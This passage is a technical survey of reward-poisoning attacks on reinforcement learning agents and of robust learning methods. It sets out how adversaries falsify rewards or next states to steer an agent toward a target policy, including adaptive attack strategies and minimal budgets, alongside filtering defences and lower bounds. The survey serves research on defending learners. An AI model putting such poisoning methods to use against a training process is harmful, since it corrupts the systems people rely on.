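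A false reward in one state can change behaviour in another. An adversary that can alter rewards only in Hot could make heating the machine unattractive by cutting the reward for running slow in Hot by a little over 0.11. For an adversary restricted to certain states, Huang and Zhu derive a test that involves only the transitions and γ. If that set of states passes, large enough false rewards there will teach the target policy whatever the true rewards are.

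### Falsification that adapts to the learner

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the adversary sees the agent's whole Q-table at every step and chooses each reward change afresh, up to a limit of Δ. The falsified rewards therefore need not follow a fixed function, and the Q-table need not converge, but its entries still end up in a band around Q*.

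The proof compares the attacked agent with two imaginary learners that follow its path, with the same states, actions, step sizes and starting table. At every step, the upper learner receives the true reward plus Δ and the lower learner receives the true reward minus Δ. If no entry in the upper learner's table is below the agent's before an update, the same is true afterward, because the new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), and both are at least as high for the upper learner. By induction, the upper learner's entries never fall below the agent's, and the same argument shows that the lower learner's never rise above them. Both learners receive consistent rewards, so if the path visits every state-action pair infinitely often, their tables converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q* − Δ/(1 − γ). The agent's table lies between theirs, so whatever the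 adversary does, each entry eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value, up to a vanishing error.

An error of e can change the agent's choice only where the action gap is at most 2e, so the band leads directly to guarantees about policies. Write g(s) for the gap between the best and second-best actions in state s, and g†(s) for the gap between the best action and the best one that the target policy allows. The second gap is zero wherever the adversary has no objection to the best action. Zhang and colleagues derive three thresholds:

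- Δ1 = ½(1 − γ) min_s g(s). Below Δ1, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy.
- Δ2 = ½(1 − γ) max_s g†(s). Below Δ2, the agent eventually rejects the target policy in at least one state, though it may not settle on the optimal policy either.
- Δ3 = ½(1 + γ) max_s g†(s). Above Δ3, a fixed falsification enforces the target policy at all but finitely many steps.

Δ1 depends on the smallest gap because a single wrong choice makes the learned policy suboptimal, while Δ2 depends on the largest gap because the adversary has to succeed in every state it targets.

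The threshold Δ3 is derived by working backwards from a modified Q-table to the falsified rewards. The adversary starts from Q* and, in the targeted states, raises the entries for target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers all others by the same amount. It then solves the Bellman equation for the rewards that would make this table correct. Each reward equals the new entry minus γ times the expected best value at the next state. The first term changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the second by at most γΔ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than Δ. The target actions have the highest values in the new table if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the largest gap in Q* between the best action and the target action in a targeted state, which is the condition Δ > Δ3.

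Δ2 and Δ3 have the same gap as a factor, so their ratio is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. In long-horizon tasks, the thresholds do not determine the outcome for most adversaries of practical interest.

### The five-state chain

Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on an agent in a row of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, so the agent should always move right. The adversary wanted it to move left in the leftmost state, where it only bumps into a wall. For this target, Δ1 = Δ2 = 0.0069 and Δ3 = 0.132.

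With a fixed falsification and a bound of Δ = 0.2, the agent's table disagreed with the target policy at 9,430 of 100,000 steps, on average over 1,000 runs. With a falsification that adapted to the learner and a bound of Δ = 1, it disagreed at only 30.4 steps. These settings differ in both bound and method, but further experiments separate the effects. Raising Δ to 1 helped the best fixed falsification only a little, while the best adaptive one then needed about 13 steps. At Δ = 0.1, adapting brought no advantage.

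The fixed falsification is slow because the agent has to reach the leftmost state by accident. It explores at random only 10% of the time and otherwise heads right. The adaptive adversary first rewards moves to the left, which brings the agent to the leftmost state, and teaches it the wrong action there. The adversary then does the same in states progressively closer to the start. In chains of 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2, the number of steps grew exponentially with chain length under fixed falsification and linearly under adaptive falsification.

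To reverse a preference in a single visit, the adaptive adversary sets the reward so that the updated entry just passes the competing entry. The required change in reward is inversely proportional to the step size. This agent used a constant step size of 0.9, which kept such reversals feasible throughout. If the step size shrinks, as the convergence theorem requires, reversals need larger changes in reward as the agent learns, so the adversary gains most by acting early.

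All the attacks enforced the target policy at Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ3. The thresholds are therefore not tight, and keeping Δ below Δ3 does not guarantee safety.

### A sharper test

The band also yields a better lower limit than Δ2. Suppose the agent settles on the target policy for good. From then on, the highest entry in each state belongs to the target action, so it tracks the value of the target policy, V^π†(s), under rewards that are at most Δ too high. In the long run it cannot exceed V^π†(s) + Δ/(1 − γ). But the band keeps the highest entry from staying below V*(s) − Δ/(1 − γ). Both can hold only if

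V*(s) − V^π†(s) ≤ 2Δ/(1 − γ) in every state s.

If the target policy's value is below the optimal value by more than this in any state, even an adaptive adversary cannot make the agent learn it. In the leftmost state of the chain, the optimal policy has value 0.385 and pushing against the wall forever has value −1, if episodes end only at the goal. The adversary therefore needs a Δ of at least 0.069, which is ten times Δ2 and not far below the 0.1 at which the attacks worked.

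On the machine, the test gives the exact answer for both of the adversary's possible aims, because a consistent falsification of the same size is enough to achieve either one.

| Adversary's aim | Δ2 | Smallest Δ that works | Δ3 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow in Cool | 0.0026 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.526, from Cool |
| Fast in Hot | 0.55 | 5.47 | 10.4 | 109.47, from Hot |

A slightly miscalibrated sensor can cause errors large enough to achieve the first aim. The second requires an adversary that can shift every reward by nearly half of the machine's full range.

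The inequality also implies that any policy the agent settles on loses at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 20Δ at γ = 0.9. Combining the bound on the values with the earlier bound on the loss from value errors gives a weaker limit of 2Δ/(1 − γ)², which is ten times as large at γ = 0.9. The weaker limit is still the right one for an agent that never settles on a policy.

An agent can keep switching between actions indefinitely when Δ lies between Δ1 and the value at which it adopts the target policy permanently. At Δ = 0.01, an adversary can raise all of the machine's rewards until every entry in the table is 0.1 too high, then lower the rewards for fast in Cool and slow in Hot. If the agent seldom tries slow in Cool, and its step size depends only on the time, the entry for slow stays near 10.57 while the entry for fast falls towards 10.43. The agent switches to slow, learns that slow is worth less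 than it estimated, and switches back, after which the adversary can start again. The agent's choice in Cool becomes permanently safe only when Δ is below Δ1 = 0.0026.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. If choosing fast in Cool earned 3 instead of 2, the gap in that state would rise from 0.053 to 0.58, and the smallest successful falsification would rise from 0.026 to 0.29. This helps only if the larger reward still reflects what the designer wants. Multiplying every reward by ten also widens the gaps, but doesn't help if the adversary's Δ grows in proportion, as it would with a sensor that misreads by a fixed percentage.

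### Tasks that resist without a defence

A cautious adversary may care more about the total amount of falsification than the size of each change, since every false reward takes effort and risks discovery. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, ask which target policies an adversary can teach while keeping total falsification growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The average falsification per episode then tends to zero, even though the agent follows the target policy in nearly every episode.

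To steer the learner toward a target policy, the adversary leaves the rewards for the target actions true and cuts the others. A competent learner tries inferior actions less and less often, so the adversary has to falsify rewards less and less often. To make the machine's agent run slow in Cool, the adversary would leave the reward for slow at 1 and cut the reward for fast from 2 to just under 1.9.

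The same method can fail for fast in Hot. Suppose the false rewards must stay within the machine's range of −10 to 2, perhaps because a range check would catch anything else. Running fast in Hot truly earns −10 at every step, which is the worst possible return, so no false reward for the other actions can make them look worse. The adversary would have to raise the reward for fast in Hot itself, and keep falsifying it for as long as the agent kept choosing that action. This protection comes entirely from the task, since the agent is an ordinary learner.

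Shared features can protect a task in a second way. In a linear MDP, a list of d numerical features describes each state–action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. A false reward for one action therefore also changes what the learner believes about other actions with similar features. For example, if a learner models the reward for a heater's low, medium and high settings as a straight line, no false rewards can make medium look strictly best, because a straight line is either flat or highest at one end.

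Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn these considerations into a test. The adversary looks for false reward weights that maximise a margin m, under three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the false rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least m.
- Wherever the agent follows the target policy, the false reward equals the true one.
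- The vector of reward weights has length at most √d at each step of the episode.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently when the states and actions are finite. The sign of the largest m determines whether an adversary can teach the target policy with little falsification. If it is positive, the adversary can do so for any learner whose average regret tends to zero. Each departure from the target policy lowers such a learner's apparent return by at least m, so the learner departs in only a vanishing share of episodes, and the adversary needs to falsify rewards only in those episodes.

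If the largest m is negative, at least one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists attacks that falsify little in total. LSVI-UCB fits Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, with no protection against false rewards. To succeed, such an attack would have to leave the rewards along the target policy almost entirely true. The learner's estimates would then give reward weights with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the result of the program. The case m = 0 also counts as resistant, although the argument there covers only adversaries that commit to one set of false reward weights. In either case, an adversary that falsifies rewards in every episode may still succeed.

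The program assumes an adversary who knows the features, transitions and rewards. An adversary who must estimate them first can still keep the total falsification to the order of T^(3/4) over T episodes, but the proof requires extra conditions on the learner and on how widely it explores.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use one feature per state–action pair and replace the limit on the weights with a per-step bound. They obtain a margin of 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ), which is positive when Δ exceeds Δ3. Zhang and colleagues' construction achieves this margin, but it may not be the largest possible, because a different falsification works on the machine at about half of Δ3.

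### Benchmark results for linear MDPs

Few realistic tasks are linear in features known in advance, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features under which three standard control tasks look approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 such representations with a positive margin and 100 without one, then attacked a learner on each for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged each attack by whether the adversary's falsification of rewards tapered off and whether the target behaviour appeared, such as Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, moving backwards.

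| Task | Predicted vulnerable: spending tapered off | Predicted vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Predicted resistant: spending did not taper off | Predicted resistant: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program's predictions are good, but they are less reliable when it predicts resistance to the adversary, which is the case that matters for safety. The target behaviour appeared anyway in 7% to 12% of those cases, whereas predictions that the adversary would succeed were almost always right.

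A more basic difficulty is that the same task produced both verdicts. Training the representation involves chance, and the researchers stopped it early and tuned its settings by hand to collect enough resistant cases. The verdict thus applies to a learned representation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that it may not hold for the original task. A designer could run the test on the features that a deployed learner will use, provided the learner does not keep changing them. Some of the attacks may also have failed because a representation from an early stage of training was too crude for the agent to learn the target behaviour, even from unfalsified rewards.

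### Choosing a policy when the rewards are already false

If the adversary has enough budget to make its target policy optimal under the rewards the agent receives, an agent that optimises those rewards will adopt that policy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that the agent can do better if it knows how the adversary works. The paper assumes that the adversary makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that puts the target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin m. It also assumes that the agent knows the transitions and has the complete table of false rewards.

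A task with a single state shows the idea. Action a truly earns 1 and action b earns 0, and the adversary wants b with a margin of 0.2. The smallest sufficient change lowers a to 0.4 and raises b to 0.6. The agent sees b ahead by exactly 0.2, which is what a minimal attack would produce. The true rewards could therefore be 0.4 + z for a and 0.6 − z for b, for any z from zero upwards. If the agent picks a with probability p, its true expected reward is

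0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) + z(2p − 1).

For p below ½, this has no lower limit, because z could be arbitrarily large. Among the remaining choices, p = ½ has the best worst case, earning 0.5 whatever z is, while the target policy would have earned 0.

With many states, the agent looks for changes to the target policy's action in a single state that lower its score under the false rewards by exactly the margin m. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards must equal the false ones plus a nonnegative credit for each of these changes. The agent then considers only policies whose scores such credits could never lower, and chooses the one that scores highest under the false rewards. This is a linear program over the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each state–action pair. The chosen policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the false ones, so the agent can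 compute a guaranteed minimum for its true score. In a chain of four states, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34.

The agent will rarely know the margin m, but given any upper limit on m, the defence finds the same policy as it would with exact knowledge. If the limit is set below m, the agent treats the false rewards as true and adopts the target policy. If the limit is very high, the agent can mistake true rewards for the result of an attack. In the single-state task, if b really earned 0.6 and a earned 0.4, the agent would still randomise even with no attack, and lose 0.1 per step.

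An adversary who knows the agent's limit can exploit it. If the agent allows for margins up to 0.2, the adversary only needs to aim for a margin of 0.3, changing each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.6, and the agent adopts b. Banihashem and colleagues leave this interaction between attacker and defender to future work.

Noise also weakens the defence, which relies on finding exact ties. When Banihashem and colleagues added random errors to the rewards after the attack, the defence missed some of the departures that reveal the attack and scored lower, though still better than the target policy. A looser definition of a tie helped with noisy data but could lower the score on clean data, where it picked up departures unrelated to the attack. Despite the guarantee on its score, the defence policy does worse than the target policy under some true reward functions consistent with the data, unless it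 meets a further condition. That condition holds when single actions have little effect on where the agent spends its time.

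## Learning accurate values when a share of the feedback is corrupted

If an adversary falsifies few rewards but can give them any value, the learner has to limit how much any single reward can change its table of value estimates. Since 2024, Maity and Mitra have developed methods for this, mostly under Huber contamination, where the adversary replaces each reward with probability ε.

### How a few false rewards defeat averaging

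Ordinary Q-learning averages its rewards, so a few false ones can shift its value estimates by any amount if they are large enough. Maity and Mitra show the consequences in a five-state example. In state 1, the agent chooses Left for a reward of d or Right for a reward of −d. After either choice, the system usually moves to a state that yields 1 per step, and it eventually enters a state that yields nothing and that it cannot leave. Both sides have the same transitions and later rewards, so the future after the first step has the same value β either way. The true values in state 1 are therefore d + β for Left and −d + β for Right.

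The adversary acts only in state 1. With probability ε, it replaces the reward for Left with −C and the reward for Right with C. If it sets C = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε, the mean reward becomes −d − κ for Left and d + κ for Right. Q-learning then converges to values that are wrong by 2d + κ, and the agent prefers Right. Because κ can be arbitrarily large, so can the error. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 0, false rewards of size 199 swap the two values exactly.

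Suppose the adversary falsifies 1% of the rewards for running the machine fast in Hot. The true mean reward there is −10, and the observed mean must exceed it by more than the action gap of 10.95 before fast looks better than slow. Replacing 1% of the rewards with z raises the observed mean by 0.01(z + 10), so any z above about 1,085 is enough. The agent then keeps the machine hot and earns a true reward of −10 at every step, although 99% of the rewards it receives for running fast there are true. If the adversary can falsify only 0.1% of the rewards, it needs false rewards of about 10,900.

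A designer who knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 2 could clip every reward to that range. False rewards could then shift the mean at any pair by at most 12ε, or 0.12 at ε = 0.01. Clipping protects the choice in Hot but not in Cool. The adversary can lower the mean reward for fast in Cool to 1.88 by replacing 1% of those rewards with −10. Alternating between fast and slow then appears to be worth 9.89, less than the 10 from always running slow. Clipping also requires a known range. Maity and Mitra assume only that the true rewards have a finite variance, so a very large reward may be genuine.

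### Filtering the rewards

The filter is a version of the trimmed mean by the statisticians Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson. The learner splits the M rewards it has received for a state-action pair into two halves. From one half, it finds a low cut-off with a share ζ of the rewards below it and a high cut-off with a share ζ above it. In the other half, it moves every reward outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then averages all the rewards in that half. No reward affects the cut-offs applied to it, because they come from different data.

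Suppose the half that the learner averages contains 100 rewards, of which 99 are close to 1 and one is a false reward of 1,000. If the upper cut-off is 1.2, the false reward raises the average by about 0.002. It would raise an ordinary average by about 10.

The share ζ has to be much larger than ε, because the number of false rewards and the position of the cut-offs both vary by chance. If p is the failure probability that the learner accepts for one estimate, the formula comes to

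ζ = 12ε + 152 log(8/p)/M.

The low cut-off lies below the high one only if ζ is less than 1/2. Even with unlimited data, this limits ε to at most about 4%. At ε = 1% and a failure probability of one in 60 million, the learner needs about 8,000 rewards for each pair. The failure probability has to be this small because the estimate must hold at every step of a long run.

With probability at least 1 − p, the trimmed mean is within

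Cσ(√ε + √(log(8/p)/M))

of the true mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and C is a constant. More data reduces only the term with M. The term with √ε remains because the filter suppresses rare true rewards along with false ones, and the rarest share ε of the true rewards can contribute as much as σ√ε to the mean.

Maity and Mitra build this filter into Q-learning as follows:

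1. Start with a table of zeros and an empty list of rewards for every state–action pair.
2. At each step, add the reported reward to the list for the current pair.
3. Compute the trimmed mean of that list.
4. During an initial waiting period, replace the result with zero. After that, replace it with zero only if its size exceeds a threshold.
5. Make the usual Q-learning update, with this number in place of the latest reward.

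The threshold guards against the rare occasions when the trimmed mean fails. It equals the error bound above, with a cautious estimate of the number of visits in place of M, plus R, the larger of σ and the largest absolute mean reward. It shrinks over time towards Cσ√ε + R. It must be loose enough to accept good estimates but tight enough to reject extreme ones. With high probability, the learner never needs it after the waiting period, but the convergence proof requires every table entry to stay within 3CR/(1 − γ) in all cases, and the threshold ensures this.

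The waiting period lets the learner visit every pair often enough. Its length is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is again the share of time the agent spends at its least-visited pair. For a run of a million steps on the machine, with an overall failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 4,900 steps if the agent chooses slow or fast by a fair coin, and about 123,000 if it picks fast only one time in ten. The fair-coin figure is too short in practice, because the cut-offs need about 8,000 rewards per pair, which takes about 32,000 steps.

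The learner must know ε, μ, σ and R in advance. An upper limit on ε is enough, but the bias guarantee then depends on that limit instead of the true rate, so allowing for 4% corruption when the true rate is 1% doubles the guaranteed bias. A variant works without σ and R, but no version yet works without μ. The variant's threshold uses a growing power of time, such as t⁵, which exceeds R = 1,000 after four steps.

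The basic analysis assumes that successive states are independent draws. In a single run they are correlated, so the learner uses only one step out of every τ. The gap τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the state barely depends on where the run started, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For a million steps and a failure probability of 5%, this factor is 26, so with a mixing time of ten steps the learner uses one step in 260.

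Up to constants and logarithms, the largest error in the table after T independent steps is at most

(initial error)/T + R/(μ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + σ√ε/(μ(1 − γ)).

The initial error decays quickly. The middle term comes from limited data and shrinks at the same 1/√T rate as in ordinary Q-learning. The last term is the bias that corruption causes, which more data does not remove. The bound does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

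### A limit for every learner

Part of this bias is unavoidable. To prove it, Maity and Mitra construct two problems that look identical to the learner but have different values. Each has a single state and a single action. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the construction is as follows:

- In problem A, the true reward is +10 with a probability of about 0.25% and otherwise 0, so its mean is about 0.025.
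- In problem B, the true reward is −10 with the same probability and otherwise 0, so its mean is about −0.025.
- The adversary fills in what is missing. In problem A, half of its false rewards are −10, a quarter are 0 and a quarter are +10. In problem B, it reverses the signs.

In both problems, the learner sees +10 in 0.5% of cases, −10 in 0.5% and 0 in 99%. At γ = 0.9, the true value is about +0.25 in one problem and −0.25 in the other. Any estimate the learner reaches from this feedback is therefore off by at least about 0.25 in one of the two problems, even with infinite data.

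In general, the rare reward has size σ/√ε and the gap between the two values is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). The construction does not depend on how often the learner visits each state-action pair, and the limit holds even for a learner that can sample every pair at every step. The bias in the upper bound therefore matches the lower bound in its dependence on σ, ε and γ, but has an extra factor of 1/μ.

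The limit also vanishes when σ is zero, meaning that the true reward at a state-action pair is always the same number. Since ε is below 1/2, more than half of the rewards in the list equal the true reward once the learner has enough of them. The median is then exactly the true reward, and the method behaves like ordinary Q-learning with true rewards. The machine as originally defined has noise-free rewards, so a learner that takes medians would find the right action even in Cool. The median cannot replace the trimmed mean when rewards are noisy and skewed. For example, it would be 0 for an action that yields a large reward in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise.

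### Updating once per batch

A later method by Maity and Mitra, BR-Async-Q, removes the factor 1/μ from the bias and also handles false next states. It updates the table only after it has collected a large batch of data:

1. Start with a table of zeros and divide the T steps into 2 log T/(1 − γ) batches of equal length.
2. Keep the table frozen during each batch. For every visited pair, store the reported rewards in one list. In a second list, store the best value that the frozen table gives for each reported next state.
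3. At the end of the batch, take the trimmed mean of the rewards for each pair and limit its size with a threshold. Limit the next-state values to a fixed range and take their ordinary average. If the agent never visited the pair, set both results to zero.
4. Move every entry a fraction α of the way towards the filtered reward plus γ times the average next-state value. Then empty the lists and begin the next batch.

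With the prescribed settings, the step size α is about 1/2, far larger than in ordinary Q-learning. The learner can take such large steps because averaging over the batch has already removed most of the noise. Each batch therefore moves the value estimates about halfway to the result of a full sweep of value iteration with a slightly wrong Bellman operator.

If the batch estimates are wrong by at most b, an error of e in the table becomes at most (1 − α(1 − γ))e + αb after the update. Repeated updates bring the error down to b/(1 − γ). All entries move together, so this calculation does not depend on how often the agent visits each pair, provided every batch contains enough visits to all of them. Writing ε_R for the rate of false rewards and ε_S for the rate of false next states, the full bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

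(initial error)/T + R/((1 − γ)^2.5 √(μT)) + the larger of σ√ε_R/(1 − γ) and Rε_S/(1 − γ)².

Under the batch bound, the bias from false rewards matches the lower bound, and the amount of data needed grows more slowly when some pairs are rare. If the agent on the machine picks fast one time in ten instead of half the time, μ falls from 1/4 to 1/100. Under the earlier bound, the learner then needs 15,625 times as much data for the same statistical error, and its bias is 25 times as large. Under the batch bound, it needs 25 times as much data and its bias stays the same.

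Maity and Mitra attribute the smaller bias to batching, which reduces noise. However, the penalty in the earlier bound seems to come from the proof rather than from updating at every step. The comparison with imaginary learners used to bound the effect of adaptive falsification also applies here. If every filtered reward is within b of the true mean, the learner's table ends up within b/(1 − γ) of the one that the same steps would produce with exact mean rewards, however rarely the agent visits a state-action pair. Rare visits make the filter take longer to become accurate, but they do not increase the bias after that.

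The batch method has its own drawbacks. It needs a lot of data even for the machine, whose table has only four entries. The guarantee starts at about 1.5 million steps if the agent chooses actions with a fair coin, and at about 56 million if it picks fast one time in ten. The learner has to store all rewards and next-state values of the current batch, and it must be given μ, σ, R and ε_R in advance. ε_S is also listed as an input, but no step of the algorithm uses it.

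### False next states

The adversary can report any number as a reward, but a false next state must be one of the states in the table. The entries of the frozen table lie within the range to which the batch method limits next-state values, so the limit has no effect and the method takes an ordinary average of these values. If a share ε_S of the reported next states is false, the average moves by at most ε_S times the difference between the highest and lowest values in the table, which is of order R/(1 − γ). The Bellman recursion multiplies this error by up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the Rε_S/(1 − γ)² term in the bound. A trimmed mean would do worse here because its error grows with √ε_S.

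Ordinary Q-learning also averages over next states, so false next states alone would give it a bias of the same order. The batch method's advantage comes from its reward filter.

The effect can be mild, as it is for the machine. Its two states differ in value by only 1.05, and most false reports would make fast look even better in Cool. To make slow look better there, the adversary's best option is to report that the machine is still hot after the agent has run it slow in Hot, which lowers the apparent value of Hot. It would have to falsify more than 11% of the reports that follow that action to succeed.

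Corruption causes more bias when the horizon is longer. If σ, R and all constants equal 1 and both corruption rates are 1%, false rewards and false next states each cause a bias of 1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the bias is 10 from false rewards and 100 from false next states.

Maity and Mitra prove no matching lower bound for false next states, but a small example shows that this growth occurs when a simulator supplies the samples. A device earns 1 per step while it works and nothing after it breaks. In the first world, it never breaks, and the adversary reports a breakdown in 1% of the samples. In the second, it breaks with a probability of just over 1% per step, and the adversary reports that it still works whenever the adversary can act. The learner sees breakdowns in 1% of the samples in both worlds. At γ = 0.9, the working device has a value of 10 in the first world and 9.17 in the second.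 For small ε_S, the difference is about γε_S/(1 − γ)².

### From accurate values to correct actions

Suppose the noise in the machine's rewards has σ = 1, and ε = 0.01. If the unknown constant in the bound is 1, the bias σ√ε/(1 − γ) is 1. An agent with enough data then reliably runs the machine slow in Hot, where the choice stays correct for errors up to 5.47. The bound does not guarantee the correct choice in Cool, where the error can be at most 0.026. A guarantee there would require ε below about seven in a million, or σ below 0.026.

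Maity and Mitra find that a value of about 100 suffices for C in the trimmed-mean bound, and they use this value in their experiments. The bound on the bias is then 100, which is too large to guarantee the right choice even in Hot. For the same numbers, the lower-bound construction gives an unavoidable error of only 0.25, so the upper bound is 400 times the lower bound.

In practice, the result depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with σ = 1 and the adversary sets 1% of the rewards far above the true ones, a trimmed mean that cuts 12% at each end is too high by about 0.018. Changing the choice in Cool takes a consistent shift of 0.026, so with this noise and enough data, the agent would get both choices right.

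With heavier tails, no learner can settle the choice in Cool. The construction behind the lower bound also works at three of the machine's pairs at once. It yields two versions of the machine that produce exactly the same observations at σ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Pair | Mean reward in version A | Mean reward in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cool, slow | 1 | 1.05 |
| Cool, fast | 2 | 1.95 |
| Hot, slow | 0 | −0.05 |
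| Best action in Cool | fast | slow |

The confusion arises because rare rewards about 10 above or below the usual level may be real or false. If a designer knows enough about the physical system to rule out such rewards, that knowledge helps more than collecting more data.

### Evaluating a fixed policy from features

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study temporal-difference (TD) learning with linear features, which evaluates a fixed policy without a table. They first show that an adversary can steer ordinary TD learning to any set of weights by corrupting a fraction of the rewards. In each state s, the adversary replaces the true reward, with probability ε, by a fixed number C(s). The learned weights then converge to (1 − ε) times the correct weights plus ε times the weights that would fit the false rewards, which the adversary controls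 by choosing the numbers C(s). In a simulation, a corruption rate of 0.1% caused a large error.

A robust version of TD with K features needs robust estimates of only K averages, one for each feature multiplied by the reward, because the rewards enter the TD update only through these products. It cannot keep a separate list of rewards for each state, because features are used to avoid storing something for every state. Filtering all the rewards together would not work either, since the learner would lose track of which features each reward belongs to.

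Maity and Mitra use the median of means for these averages. The learner takes samples from the run that are spaced widely enough to be nearly independent, divides them into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the bucket averages. It needs at least 12 buckets for every false reward it expects. At ε = 0.01, each bucket holds about eight rewards, and only about one bucket in twelve contains a false reward. However large that reward is, it distorts only its own bucket's average. Some error remains because an average of about 1/(12ε) rewards still has noise of order σ√ε.

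As in the robust versions of Q-learning, the learner waits until it has enough data, and resets the estimates to zero if they exceed a threshold. The expected squared error of the weights is then at most of order

τR²G/T + εR²G, where G = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²).

Here τ is a mixing time, R is at least 1 and accounts for both the noise and the largest mean reward, and ω measures how well the run covers the features. If each state has its own feature, ω is the share of time the policy spends in its least-visited state. Features that are nearly redundant also make ω small. The term with T shrinks as the run gets longer, while the term with ε remains.

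Taking the square root turns the remaining term into a bias of order R√(εK)/(ω(1 − γ)). The lower bound is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), so the dependence on ε and γ cannot be improved, but the factor √K/ω might be. This factor can dominate the bias when coverage is poor. If ω is 0.01, for example, it multiplies the bias by at least 100. The learner must also know ε, R, ω and the mixing time in advance. The method only evaluates a given policy, because the proof requires the TD update to be linear in the weights, and the maximum over actions makes the Q-learning update nonlinear. Maity and Mitra leave robust Q-learning with features to future work.

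### What the simulations test

Maity and Mitra tested the batch method on a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. The adversary set corrupted rewards to about −10^6 and replaced corrupted next states with random ones. At corruption rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, ordinary Q-learning made very large errors, while the batch method settled close to Q*. The same happened at a corruption rate of 20% with three levels of noise. In a further test, the adversary used false rewards of −10^8 and corrupted rewards at a higher rate than next states (up to 2% and 1%, respectively). The main results are averages over 100 runs.

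These false rewards are easy to recognise, because true mean rewards in the grid world are at most 10. The adversary in the lower bound would be much harder to detect, because its false rewards would be only about 22 above or below the usual level for ε = 0.01 and the noise variance of 5 used in most of these tests. The short horizon also helps the learner, since 1/(1 − γ) is only 2 at γ = 0.5. Every test included both kinds of corruption, so the method's gain on false next states cannot be separated from its gain on false rewards.

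The measured errors are in the values, and in this setting they are a poor guide to the quality of the policy. At a rate of 0.1%, false rewards of −10^6 lower every mean reward by about 1,000 and every value by about 2,000. But the adversary treats all state-action pairs alike, so this shift cancels when the agent compares actions. Random next states likewise add about the same amount to every action's value. In the limit, ordinary Q-learning would therefore learn very wrong values but nearly the right policy. Over a realistic run, however, the noise from the rare false rewards could still exceed the differences between actions.

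Some of the settings also fall outside the theory. At a corruption rate of 20%, the formula for the cut-offs would trim 240% of the data at each end, so the simulation must have used different cut-offs. Another experiment used batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, while the theorem requires several million. The grid world has 4,000 state–action pairs, so even the longest batch averages only 2.5 visits per pair. The theorem therefore does not explain good results in these settings, which suggest that the method is more robust than the theorem guarantees.

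The step-by-step method has had more demanding tests. Maity and Mitra ran it on three standard tasks in which the adversary attacked the events that matter most, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%:

| Task | What the adversary falsified | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake: cross a grid without falling into a hole | Reward of 1 for reaching the goal | Down to −10^9 |
| CliffWalking: take the shortest safe path along a cliff | Penalty of −100 for stepping off the cliff | Up to +10^5 |
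| Taxi: pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place | Reward of 20 for a correct drop-off | Down to −10^6 |

They tested the learned policies in an environment without false rewards, where the robust learners came closer to the optimal policy than ordinary Q-learning did. Rewards recorded during training can be a misleading measure of performance. In CliffWalking, the optimal policy reaches the goal in 13 steps for a return of −13, but an agent that keeps stepping off the cliff can collect very large false rewards, so its recorded returns are high even as its behaviour gets worse. In Taxi, recorded returns can be very low while the agent improves, because many of its successes are recorded as large penalties.

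Filtering can also help when there is no adversary. In another test, Maity and Mitra used uncorrupted rewards with heavy tails. Rare extreme rewards repeatedly disrupted ordinary Q-learning, while the filtered version remained stable.

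## Handling corrupted rewards in exploration, neural networks and language models

Robust averaging works when the learner has many rewards for every state–action pair, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect them. A few false rewards early on can make the best action look poor, so that the agent stops taking it and doesn't receive the true rewards that would correct the mistake.

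### Exploration under a corruption budget

Work on exploration measures the damage by regret. Experience comes in T episodes of H steps each, and the learner picks a policy π_t for episode t. Its regret is

Σ_t (V* − V^π_t),

where V* is the best policy's expected return in one episode. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, count only true rewards in both values, so a false reward can mislead the learner but cannot improve its score.

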